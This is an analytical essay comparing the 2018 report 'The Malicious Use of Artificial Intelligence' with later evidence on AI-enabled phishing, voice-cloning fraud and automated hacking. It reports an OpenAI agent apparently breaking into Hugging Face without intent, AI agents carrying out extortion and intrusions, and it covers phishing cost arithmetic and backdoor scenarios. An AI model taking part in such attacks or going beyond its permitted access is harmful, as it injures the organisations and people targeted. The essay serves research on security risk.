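# Digital security threats in the 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

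## What the 2018 report forecast for digital security

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a February 2018 report on how criminals, states and other hostile actors might use AI to undermine security, and how to prevent it. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the work, with 24 co-authors from universities, think tanks, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the security company Endgame and the AI company OpenAI. The report divides the subject into digital, physical and political security. It defines digital security as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, meaning that data stays secret, nobody tampers with it, and services keep running.

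The report began as a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", which Brundage and Avin chaired in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics gave talks, and the participants worked through possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The co-authors did further research over the following year and sent a draft to the participants and other experts. Not every participant endorsed the report, and the co-authors acknowledged "many disagreements" among themselves.

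*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only cases in which someone intends harm, either by deploying AI or by compromising someone else's AI system. It excludes accidents, as well as indirect effects such as mass unemployment and races in which developers neglect safety. The technology must already exist, at least as a research demonstration, or be plausible within five years, or by about February 2023. This limit applies to the technology rather than the attacks, and the report places the period after malicious uses and defences against them have become common at five or more years away. The University of Cambridge's launch statement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave a looser window of "the coming decade", and co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke there of the next five to ten years.

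Phishing means tricking people into giving up sensitive information by posing as someone trustworthy, which is roughly the definition in the entry *phishing* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. Brundage and colleagues also counted messages that get the victim to do something, such as send money. Spear phishing uses a deceptive message written for one person, based on facts about that person. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to break the software's security, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it. NIST's entry *zero day attack* also includes flaws in hardware and firmware. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools. Such agents were mostly a prospect in 2018, but they matter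 a good deal in the later record.

### From six properties to three kinds of change

With no documented AI attacks to extrapolate from, Brundage and colleagues reasoned from general properties of the technology. They listed six:

- AI is dual-use. A system that examines software for vulnerabilities is useful to the defender who wants to patch them and to the attacker who wants to get in.
- AI systems are commonly efficient and scalable. "Efficient" means that a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. "Scalable" means that more computing power, or more copies, lets it do the task many more times.
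- AI systems can exceed human ability. The authors saw no principled reason why human performance should be the ceiling on most tasks.
- AI can increase anonymity and psychological distance, because an attacker who automates an attack need not deal with the victim.
- AI developments diffuse rapidly. At the time, other researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, and papers often came with source code.
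- AI systems have unresolved vulnerabilities of their own, such as susceptibility to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to make a model misread them.

The first kind of change that they derived is the expansion of existing threats: more actors, more frequent attacks and more targets for attacks that already exist. Efficient systems that diffuse widely let more people afford an attack. Scalable systems let those who could already afford it attack more often. The widening of targets follows from both, and a little arithmetic shows why. An attack on a given person pays when the chance of success times the expected haul exceeds the cost of the attempt. Suppose that a well-researched message takes $100 of skilled labour and works one time in twenty. Then only victims who would yield more than $2,000 are worth the trouble. Cut the cost to $1 and the threshold falls to $20. (These figures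 are only an illustration.)

Anonymity and psychological distance could also expand the threat, because people who expect to escape detection and feel little for the victim may be more willing to attack. As evidence, the report cites military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and frequently develop post-traumatic stress. This is weak support for a claim about cybercrime, because attackers seldom saw their victims even before AI.

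New threats, the second kind, come from two of the properties. The first is AI's potential to exceed human ability, which could allow attacks that people could not carry out unaided. The report's main example is imitating a particular person's voice. Another is malware that has to act without instructions because the machine it has infected has no network connection. The second property is AI's unresolved vulnerabilities, because anyone who deploys an AI system is exposed to attacks that would not work on a person. When many copies of the same system are in use, one malicious input can cause them all to fail at once.

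The third kind is a change in the typical character of threats, and it has four traits.

| Attacks become | Properties behind the forecast | The authors' example |
|---|---|---|
| More effective | Efficiency, scalability, potential to exceed human ability | Spear phishing on a scale that only generic phishing had reached |
| More finely targeted | Efficiency and scalability, applied to finding and studying victims | Selecting people by wealth or political association |
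| Harder to attribute | Anonymity | An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon instead of going in person |
| More likely to exploit AI systems | Unresolved vulnerabilities, together with the spread of AI | No separate example |

Dual use is more of a background condition for these changes, since it doesn't produce any of them by itself. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" gives it as the reason for doubting that researchers can simply avoid producing work that attackers can use.

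The third kind of forecast lists four changes, but some of them overlap with each other and with the first two kinds. Attackers have had to choose between many crude attempts and a few careful ones. A system that does careful work with little human effort eases that trade-off, which makes attacks both more effective and more finely targeted. It also drives the expansion of existing threats, and the report uses spear phishing as its example for all three. The forecast that attackers will exploit AI systems more often repeats half of the "new threats" forecast and adds the assumption that AI systems will spread. A wave of personalised phishing that took attackers little effort should therefore count as one confirmed prediction, although it would match the forecasts of expansion, effectiveness and fine targeting.

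The third kind does add a claim about proportions. If crude and careful phishing grew at the same rate, the typical message would not change, but the report forecast that careful phishing would grow faster. That seems reasonable, because crude phishing was already so cheap that AI could hardly make it cheaper. Attribution is the most independent of the four traits, but it has the least argument behind it. Its only example is a physical weapon, and the report described tracing a cyberattack as "a notoriously difficult problem" even without AI.

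### The scenarios, and how to grade them

For digital security the authors sketched eight scenarios:

- Attackers automate social engineering, with messages that imitate the victim's real contacts and, later, chatbots that win trust over long conversations.
- They speed up vulnerability discovery, and the writing of exploits, by learning from past flaws in code.
- They use more sophisticated hacking tools, which choose targets, evade detection and react to what the target does.
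- They mount human-like denial of service, in which a crowd of automated visitors, clicking at human speed, overwhelms a website.
- They hand over criminal service tasks such as processing payments and talking to ransomware victims.
- They choose victims by estimating wealth and willingness to pay from online behaviour.
- They attack the AI in applications, for instance by poisoning data to plant a backdoor in a consumer product.
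- They extract proprietary models by sending many inputs and observing the outputs.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" illustrates its digital security forecast with two short fictional scenarios. In one, the administrator of a security robot opens a model train brochure that contains malware. An AI system has used her online profile to identify what would tempt her, but a human freelancer builds the exploit. In the other, large companies use neural networks to find bugs in their own software, and a year or two later criminals use the same method to create ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices. Fully patched systems mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and connected gadgets do not.

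"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" also says that its scenarios are "not intended to be definitive forecasts". It says some might not be technically possible within five years, others might be possible but never happen, and some were already happening in a limited form. A scenario that had not happened by February 2023 is therefore not a failed prediction, and the authors deserve only modest credit for one that had, especially if researchers had already demonstrated it.

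The three general changes are fairer to grade, because the report presents them as expectations. They are still loose, since they come without probabilities or rates and hold only "absent the development of adequate defenses". If some attack failed to grow, one could always credit the defenders. The most testable version is probably the digital chapter's central concern, that an attacker with a given amount of skill and resources could mount larger and more numerous attacks than before. That can be checked, at least in principle, by comparing what people of modest skill manage to do with and without AI.

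### The record in 2018 and in 2022

When the 2018 report was written, all publicly disclosed offensive uses of AI were experiments by security researchers, such as a system from the company ZeroFox that wrote spear phishing tweets. The US defence research agency DARPA had also staged the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated hacking systems. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack. They thought one was likely soon, if it had not happened already, and warned that outsiders might be unable to tell a phishing campaign run with AI from one run with human labour or simple scripts.

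As a sign of expert opinion, the report cited a survey at Black Hat, a large security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The figure deserves less weight than it has had. Cylance, which sold AI-based security products, polled 100 attendees and published the result in *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017). The headline matches the report's version, but in Cylance's account of the result, 62% saw only "a high possibility" that hackers could use AI for offensive purposes. With 100 respondents, sampling error alone is about ten percentage points either way.

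Some practitioners said that attacks using AI had already begun. In Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2017 article cited by Brundage and colleagues, Cylance's Brian Wallace said that hackers had used AI "for quite some time". The author Marc Goodman agreed, but the AI tools listed in the article's account of Goodman's view include ransomware and scripted floods of web traffic. Staffan Truvé of the security firm Recorded Future disagreed, saying that criminals got what they needed from simpler automation and had no reason to pay for something new. Much of this dispute is about what counts as AI, and on a strict definition the 2018 baseline for such attacks is close to zero.

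Two months before the 2018 report's five-year forecast period ended, *The security threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (Aksela, Marchal and colleagues, 2022) found "little evidence of AI-enabled attacks in the wild". Aksela and colleagues, who worked at the security company WithSecure, wrote the review for Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, which published it on 13 December 2022. The only confirmed reports concerned impersonation with cloned voices and deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of a real person). The review's two leading cases were a July 2019 call that cost a UK-based energy company $243,000 and a 2020 fraud in which criminals imitated a bank director's voice to order transfers of $35 million, only some of which went through. Commentators had also suspected AI in a 2019 attack on the odd-jobs marketplace TaskRabbit and in a data breach at Instagram the same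 year, but Aksela and colleagues dismissed both suspicions as conjecture.

Their explanation for the short list affects how the 2018 forecasts can be judged. An attacker's AI usually runs on the attacker's own machines, which investigators rarely get to examine, and what reaches the victim looks like an ordinary attack done well. Voice cloning is the exception, because no earlier technology could do it convincingly. The evidence can therefore confirm a new threat, such as the cloned voices that were the 2018 report's main example of one, but it can hardly show the expansion of existing threats, which was the report's central forecast. The near-empty record in 2022 is weak evidence that expansion had failed to happen and no evidence that it had happened. When Aksela and colleagues called it "very likely" that states already used AI for reconnaissance, they were inferring this from means and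 motive.

They also listed reasons why attackers might really have held back: criminals mostly lacked AI skills, good training data on computer networks was scarce, and conventional methods were still profitable, as Truvé had argued five years earlier. In the Finnish National Emergency Supply Agency's *Artificial intelligence will shape future cyberattacks*, Sauli Pahlman of Traficom's cyber security centre said that AI might not bring completely new types of attack in the near future, but could increase their scale and make new targets reachable once attacks no longer depended on criminals' time.

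Aksela and colleagues then made their own forecast, which in effect pushed back much of the 2018 list. They expected AI-enabled spear phishing, impersonation and target selection to become realistic threats within two years, and automated vulnerability discovery in two to five years. They expected malware that plans and runs its own campaign to take more than five years, putting it beyond December 2027. They based that last estimate on the models of 2022, which struggled to generate valid machine code, learned too slowly by trial and error to practise on a live target unnoticed, and were too large to hide inside malware.

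## Spear phishing, impersonation and other labour-intensive crime

Spear phishing takes skilled work because someone has to find a worthwhile target, research that person's contacts and write a message tailored to the target. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to do part of this work, easing the trade-off between sending many crude messages and sending a few careful ones. They also thought attackers might no longer need to speak the victim's language.

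### When a message pays

Suppose an attacker sends N messages. Each message has a chance p of getting a click, each click has a chance q of leading to a payment, and the average payment is V. Each message costs c, and the tool that produces the messages costs F to build. Then:

profit = N(pqV − c) − F

In a hypothetical example, one message in 200 leads to a payment. A message that takes $5 of someone's time is then worth sending only to people who would pay more than $1,000, while an automated message costing $0.05 is worth sending to anyone who would pay more than $10. If both kinds succeed equally often and the tool costs $10,000, automation saves $4.95 a message and becomes cheaper than writing by hand above about 2,020 targets. Making a profit takes more targets. If victims pay $100 on average, each automated message earns 45 cents after its own cost, so the attacker needs about 22,000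 targets to recover the cost of the tool.

This argument depends mainly on the assumption that automated and handwritten messages succeed equally often. If automated messages get fewer clicks, the attacker should still write by hand to the most valuable victims and automate the rest. The experiments are therefore mainly useful for estimating the success rate, p.

### What the experiments found

The experiment that Brundage and colleagues cited came from the security company ZeroFox. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, Seymour and Tully (2016) described a program that picked out Twitter users who looked valuable or easy to fool. It wrote each of them a tweet on a topic from their own posts, with a harmless link, and sent it at the hour when they were usually active. In a test on 90 users, between 30% and 66% clicked. The range is wide because automated crawlers also visit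 links on social media. In *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) explained that 30% of the visits came through Twitter itself, which they took to be from real people, and another 36% came from countries where crawlers seemed unlikely.

A two-hour test also compared the program with a person. The program reached 819 users and got at most 275 clicks, while the person reached 129 and got at most 49. The person did slightly better per message (38% against 34%), so the program got more clicks only because it reached more users. This illustrates the trade-off between reach and success per message, but on a platform where readers tolerated broken English. Honey-Phish, an earlier attempt to automate phishing emails, had drawn two responses from 41 messages.

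Large language models removed the language problem, but at first their phishing emails were less effective than those written by people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails on 112 participants and found click rates of up to 44% for GPT-4 and up to 79% for a manual method based on the psychology of persuasion. A year later the gap seemed to have closed. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI agent searched the web for each person in the AI groups and compiled a profile, which was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote the email for about four cents. A peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability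 to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), has the same click rates.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which targeted 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of the university's own phishing training. Given only an email address, small open models running on a single graphics processor read the top search results for it, summarised the person and wrote a message, all for less than three cents. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 emails by hand from the same kind of information, with five minutes to research each one and two to write it.

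| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI, with human edits | 56% | – |
| Targeted, written by a person | 54% | 24.2% |

The difference in overall level is easy to explain, because Heiding's participants had signed up to receive emails, whereas the Braunschweig staff had received a warning a week before the phishing began. The studies also disagree over whether AI matches a person, but Heiding and colleagues had only about 25 people in each group, so their result is compatible with a gap of well over 20 percentage points in either direction. They also used a much stronger model than Czybik and colleagues, who regard their 10.0% as a lower bound. Neither team tested anything close to the best models of late 2026, which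 would probably do better.

The human experts in Heiding's comparison were also unusual in writing one email for the whole group, an invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project. It did as well as emails that the AI had tailored to each person, which suggests that a good guess about what a group wants can work as well as researching each member. Heiding and colleagues doubted that a shared email would work on a larger and more varied audience, and automation probably has its real advantage with audiences of that kind.

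Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of personalisation when they say it "almost triples" the click rate. Only staff with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to staff with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information, and those people clicked more often, at rates from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the subgroup and the email. Among people with public information, the personalised emails did a bit less than twice as well as the generic ones, which is still a large gain for three cents.

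More information about the victim did not reliably make phishing emails more effective. In Braunschweig, the third of staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of personalised emails, hardly more than the rate at which similar colleagues clicked on generic ones. Everyone else clicked on more than 12% of personalised emails. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase it and drift off topic. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found something similar in about 18,000 emails generated from 200 public Instagram accounts but never sent. Typically, the model used only one or two real details about the person and invented the rest.

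Wrong details can also make a phishing email look suspicious. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 US workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs, from the employer's name up to a colleague and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that a worker would choose to open the link rose by 28%. Workers became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the message came through an odd channel. They knew that the emails were fake, so the study measured how plausible they found the emails rather than how they behaved with real ones.

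### From clicks to money

A click in these experiments led to a survey or a training page. Nobody typed in a real password or sent money, so the experiments measure p but not q or V. In a real attack, the victim may back out at the login page, the account may need a second form of authentication, or the bank may stop the transfer. Even if the theft succeeds, the criminal still has to collect and launder the proceeds.

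Heiding and colleagues estimated the profits anyway. They set q at 0.6%, 2.35% or 7.9%, which are rates at which ordinary marketing turns clicks into sales. They took V to be $136, from an industry estimate, and F to be $16,120, the cost of 260 hours of programming. They concluded that AI beats human experts financially at around 5,000 targets, although the inputs they list give a figure nearer 6,000. At that size, the AI would often still lose money, but less than the experts would. To earn more than an ordinary job pays at Russian wages, the attacker would need 2,859 targets at the highest value of q, 10,213 at the middle one and 54,123 at the lowest.

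Their comparison overstates the labour of the human experts. It counts half an hour for every target, but in the experiment one email served about 25 people. That works out to 72 seconds per person, close to the one minute counted for the AI emails. The results also depend heavily on the click rate. If Heiding's 54% is replaced with Braunschweig's 10% and everything else stays the same, the middle break-even point rises from about 10,000 targets to about 90,000, and at the lowest value of q every message loses money. On the other hand, coding agents have made the estimate of 260 hours of programming look much too high, and a lower figure would reduce the break-even point.

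The Braunschweig results also suggest roughly when a human writer is still worth the money. Seven minutes of work costs about $4 at $34.55 an hour, the US average that Heiding and colleagues used. If 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the extra clicks a person gets are worth more than $4 only when the average payment exceeds about $1,200. Below that, the cheaper email is more profitable even though it gets fewer clicks. The exact threshold means little because it combines numbers from two very different studies, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI had weakened the trade-off without eliminating it.

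Spam filters could reduce the returns from phishing by stopping messages before anyone reads them, but the evidence on how well they work conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails that Heiding and colleagues gave it and raised no false alarms. But they included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which would be too high for office use. Czybik and colleagues had the university exempt their server from filtering during their experiment. When they tested 3,949 of their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged one.

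### Cloned voices and faces

Voice imitation, the 2018 report's main example of a new threat, differs economically from phishing emails because a criminal can profit from cloning a voice even if they use it only once, as in the 2019 call to the UK-based energy company. Brundage and colleagues also thought that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat.

Official figures now give a rough measure of such frauds. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). There were 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-linked losses, according to AARP, an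 advocacy group for older Americans.

Most of the AI-linked losses came from investment fraud, which often uses fake videos of public figures. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports $632 million in AI-linked investment fraud losses, about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud overall. AI-linked losses from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss or supplier to redirect payments, were just over $30 million, or about 1% of the $3 billion total that IC3 gives for that crime. Distress calls in a relative's cloned voice accounted for little more than $5 million.

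These figures depend on victims mentioning AI when they complain, and the FBI has said they may be too low. They are almost certainly far too low for written fraud, where AI leaves no visible trace. They are probably closer for cloned voices, because someone who has sent money to a "grandson" in trouble usually talks to the real one soon afterwards and works out what happened. Many victims never report anything, but on this evidence voice-cloning fraud, which has had the most publicity, is a small part of the total.

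### Choosing victims and setting ransoms

In the 2018 report's scenarios, criminals also use AI to choose victims by wealth and willingness to pay, and to converse with victims of ransomware, which locks or steals data and demands payment. Seymour and Tully's program already selected victims in a simple way, by sorting Twitter users into clusters and targeting the one with features such as many followers and job titles like "CEO".

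In August 2025, a threat intelligence report from Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000. This comes close to the forecast about willingness to pay, although Brundage and colleagues had expected estimates based on online behaviour, which is poorer data than the victim's own accounts. Their scenario also included negotiating with victims, which is much harder than writing a ransom note.

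### What criminals say to each other

A single case can't show how common a practice is, so researchers have studied the forums where criminals trade tools and advice. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages going back over 15 years. It found plenty of interest in generative AI but little disruption. Generative AI had not noticeably lowered the skill needed to enter cybercrime, and most adopters used ordinary commercial products rather than special criminal ones.

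The exceptions to Hughes and colleagues' main finding matter more here than the finding itself. They found the most disruptive uses in running fake accounts, manipulating search results, some romance scams, and writing the first messages that draw victims in. Criminals had already partly automated these repetitive jobs. This is roughly what one would expect from the formula, because a small saving on each message adds up when an operation sends many.

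Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, studied eight years of posts on Dread, a Reddit-like forum on the anonymous Tor network. They sorted nine fraud communities into six stages, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the proceeds. AI had spread quickly through the communities that share knowledge but had left the operational ones "largely untouched". The last two stages, execution and extraction, each consist of one small community, about banks and money laundering respectively. Together these hold less than 5% of the posts and comments, so they would contain few mentions of AI even if their members were as keen on it as everyone else.

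Forum posts are a poor measure of how much criminals use AI. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to translate an email has no reason to tell anyone, and people who do post about AI may never have used it for a crime. Hughes and colleagues also excluded states and serious organised crime, which have the most to spend and the least need to ask strangers for help. Forums are better evidence of what criminals must do in the open, such as selling a tool or teaching beginners. The finding that beginners have gained little therefore deserves more weight than any estimate of how many phishing emails AI now writes.

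AI companies can see criminals' actual use of AI, as in the extortion case, but only when those criminals are their own customers. Czybik and colleagues ran their attack models on their own hardware because a careful criminal would do the same.

### More effective, and more finely targeted?

Brundage and colleagues used "more effective" to mean that highly effective attacks would become more typical. The experiments support the reasoning behind this forecast. A program can now write an email for a few cents that does nearly twice as well as a generic one, even with small models and forewarned victims. That capability arrived late. Of the experiments described here, only the one on Twitter took place before the five-year horizon ended in February 2023. It is much less clear whether the typical attack has changed. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate from the security company Barracuda Networks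 that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails, although it is involved in 66% of breaches. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% in 2025, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other drivers of fraud, such as cryptocurrency. The forecast looks right about attackers' capabilities and is probably right about the direction in which their actual attacks are changing.

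"More finely targeted" covers both fitting the message to the victim and choosing victims carefully, which need not go together. Fitting the message has become cheap, though often only a detail or two is real. But cheaper messages also give attackers less reason to choose victims carefully, which partly undercuts the 2018 report's forecast. An attacker who spends $5 on each message has to be selective. At five cents it is easier to write to everyone, and Brundage and colleagues themselves expected attackers to become "less discriminate in their choice of targets". Careful selection still makes sense when each victim takes real effort later on, as in extortion or a long romance scam, and the one well-documented case is of that kind. Francia and colleagues point out that industry reports measure phishing in too many different ways to establish whether it is becoming more or less targeted overall.

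## Automated vulnerability discovery and hacking

Phishing gives an attacker access to a system by fooling a person. The 2018 report also predicted that AI would automate the technical side of hacking: finding vulnerabilities, writing exploits for them and hiding malware from security software. Most of the evidence on this prediction dates from 2026.

### The evidence in 2018

In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, research teams entered programs that attacked one another and defended themselves without human help. The winning program then fared poorly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues still agreed with DARPA that such systems would improve rapidly. They pointed especially to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

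Companies already looked for flaws by fuzzing, or running a program on many varied inputs to see which ones make it misbehave. Most inputs reveal nothing useful, so the hope was that a neural network could steer the search towards unusual states of the program, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to concentrate on promising positions in Go.

Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, a co-author of the report, did some of the research on hiding malware. He and colleagues had trained one system to generate internet addresses that malware could contact and that neither people nor software could tell from legitimate ones. They had used reinforcement learning to train another to alter malicious programs so that antivirus software would miss them. Both were laboratory demonstrations, but Brundage and colleagues expected criminals and states to adopt similar methods. Security products give an attacker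 quick feedback on whether a change has worked, and someone who attacks many targets can learn from all of them.

Neural-network fuzzing also appears in the report's second fictional scenario, where criminals use it to create ransomware called WannaLaugh. They keep adding new exploits, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each to get their data back. Software makers stop the epidemic by having healthy computers break into infected ones and delete the malware, but this also wrecks millions more devices and disrupts heating and lighting. No AI-driven epidemic of this size has happened, but the idea that defenders would get the method first and people who were slow to patch would suffer later has proved fairly accurate.

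### What language models changed

Reinforcement learning did turn out to matter, but indirectly. AI companies use it to train general-purpose language models, which attackers can then use without training anything themselves. In 2018 a criminal would have needed a separate learning system for each task and an environment to train it in, a requirement that Aksela and colleagues still considered a serious obstacle in 2022. A language model already has broad knowledge of code and past attacks, and its user can describe a new task in a sentence.

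Language models also find different kinds of flaws from those fuzzers find. Suppose a website requires a second proof of identity in every case except one, which the programmer assumed was safe. A fuzzer will probably miss the problem because nothing crashes. A language model can read the code, infer what the programmer intended and notice that the exception defeats the purpose of the check. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this as a strength of the best models, although they still struggled with complicated authorisation rules in large organisations.

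AI agents can also act on what the model works out, using ordinary hacking tools. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an unnamed internet provider. The attacker was querying subscriber records about seven minutes after the first recovered command, planted remote-access programs on three more servers within 13 minutes, and changed logins, tools and routes whenever something failed. Microsoft called the techniques largely familiar. It traced the operation to a copy of CyberStrikeAI, a platform for authorised security testing, but could not tell how the operator and the AI had divided the work.

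Malware can also query a language model. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns instructions on where to tap. This avoids hiding a model inside the malware, which Aksela and colleagues had thought capable models were too large for. PROMPTSPY therefore needs a network connection and a working Gemini account, unlike the hypothetical self-sufficient malware described in the 2018 report, which would operate on machines with no network connection. Google has disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY.

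### The record from November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI became known in May 2026. Criminals planned to use it widely against a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication but required a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

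Google's evidence that AI was involved is the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked for help with the code. Google still has "high confidence" that AI supported both finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and the flaw was a logical one, a kind that language models are good at spotting.

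That summer, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently without aiming at specific targets. The 2018 report covered only malicious intent, so its forecasts left out unintended intrusions.

In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers who used AI agents to build and run a credential theft operation in under six hours. Riley (2026) notes in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets.

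On 16 November, Google reported an attack by a system that investigators had found on an exposed server and named exploit_agent. The system combined several AI agents and language models. It watched for patches to popular web software, inferred the flaw that each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Data on the server suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google believes this was the first attack in which no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Someone still had to set up the system beforehand.

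Government agencies reported much wider use of similar tools that month. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Italy's incident response team had watched AI agents break into many systems within a few hours.

The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports Switzerland's first five confirmed AI-assisted cyberattacks. Four succeeded, including two of the three on critical infrastructure operators, though without major disruption. This high success rate is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because some of the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is much more likely to notice an agent that got in than one that failed.

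None of these incidents was the human-like denial-of-service attack listed in the 2018 report. Some of the attacks in Britain caused downtime, but downtime can also be a side effect of a break-in or heavy scanning. A human-like attack would be hard to document because, if it worked, its automated traffic would look like a sudden surge of real visitors.

### Unknown flaws and patched ones

The record mixes up weaknesses that call for quite different defences.

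| Weakness | What the attacker has to do | What protects the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | Discover a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about | The maker finding and fixing it first |
| Patched flaw, or "n-day" | Work out the flaw from the patch or the public description | Installing the patch quickly |
| Poor set-up, such as a default password or a leaked key | Look in enough places | Routine maintenance |

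Zero-days are the most impressive of these, but exploit_agent went after patched flaws. Google suggested a reason, which is that a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to study, whereas a search for an unknown flaw can go on forever. Speed also matters more with a patched flaw, because the supply of victims keeps shrinking. Suppose that every ten days half of the remaining vulnerable systems receive the patch. An exploit that takes 30 days to write will find one system in eight still open, while an exploit that takes one day will find 93% of them. The faster attacker gets more than seven times as many targets from the same flaw. (The patching rate is invented for illustration.)

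Events in late August 2026 show how short the delay has become. Attackers had exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on language models hit hundreds of organisations. According to the security company GreyNoise, the attackers took control of one organisation's whole network within minutes.

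However, exploits written quickly don't always work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October release of patches for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

Google's count of exploited zero-days has also risen, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 11 a month, fewer than one month in 400 would have 22 or more. But attackers often chain flaws together, as they did with PaperCut, so zero-days aren't independent and a single campaign can add several to the count.

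Even if the rise is real, the count doesn't show that AI caused it. It covers only zero-days that somebody caught in use, so better detection raises it, and it doesn't record how attackers found the flaws. AI could also raise the count indirectly, because an attacker who has been saving a zero-day has a reason to use it now if defenders' AI is likely to find the same flaw soon. Of the two clearest AI cases, exploit_agent used patched flaws, which don't belong in the count, and the May exploit may never have reached a victim.

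### Who gets patched, and how fast

Brundage and colleagues hoped that defenders would use AI to find flaws first, and this is happening on a large scale. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find vulnerabilities and another, CodeMender, to fix them. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported on 3 November that, according to Richard Horne, who runs the UK NCSC, the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Project DROMOS, an AI pilot in the British government's networks, found hundreds of potential security issues, some critical. At that point experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found.

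A patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. A company whose software updates overnight still gains from almost every vulnerability that AI uncovers, but one that takes a month to patch may be worse off during that month than if nobody had found the flaw. AI-assisted bug hunting therefore widens the security gap between fast and slow patchers, even when only defenders do it.

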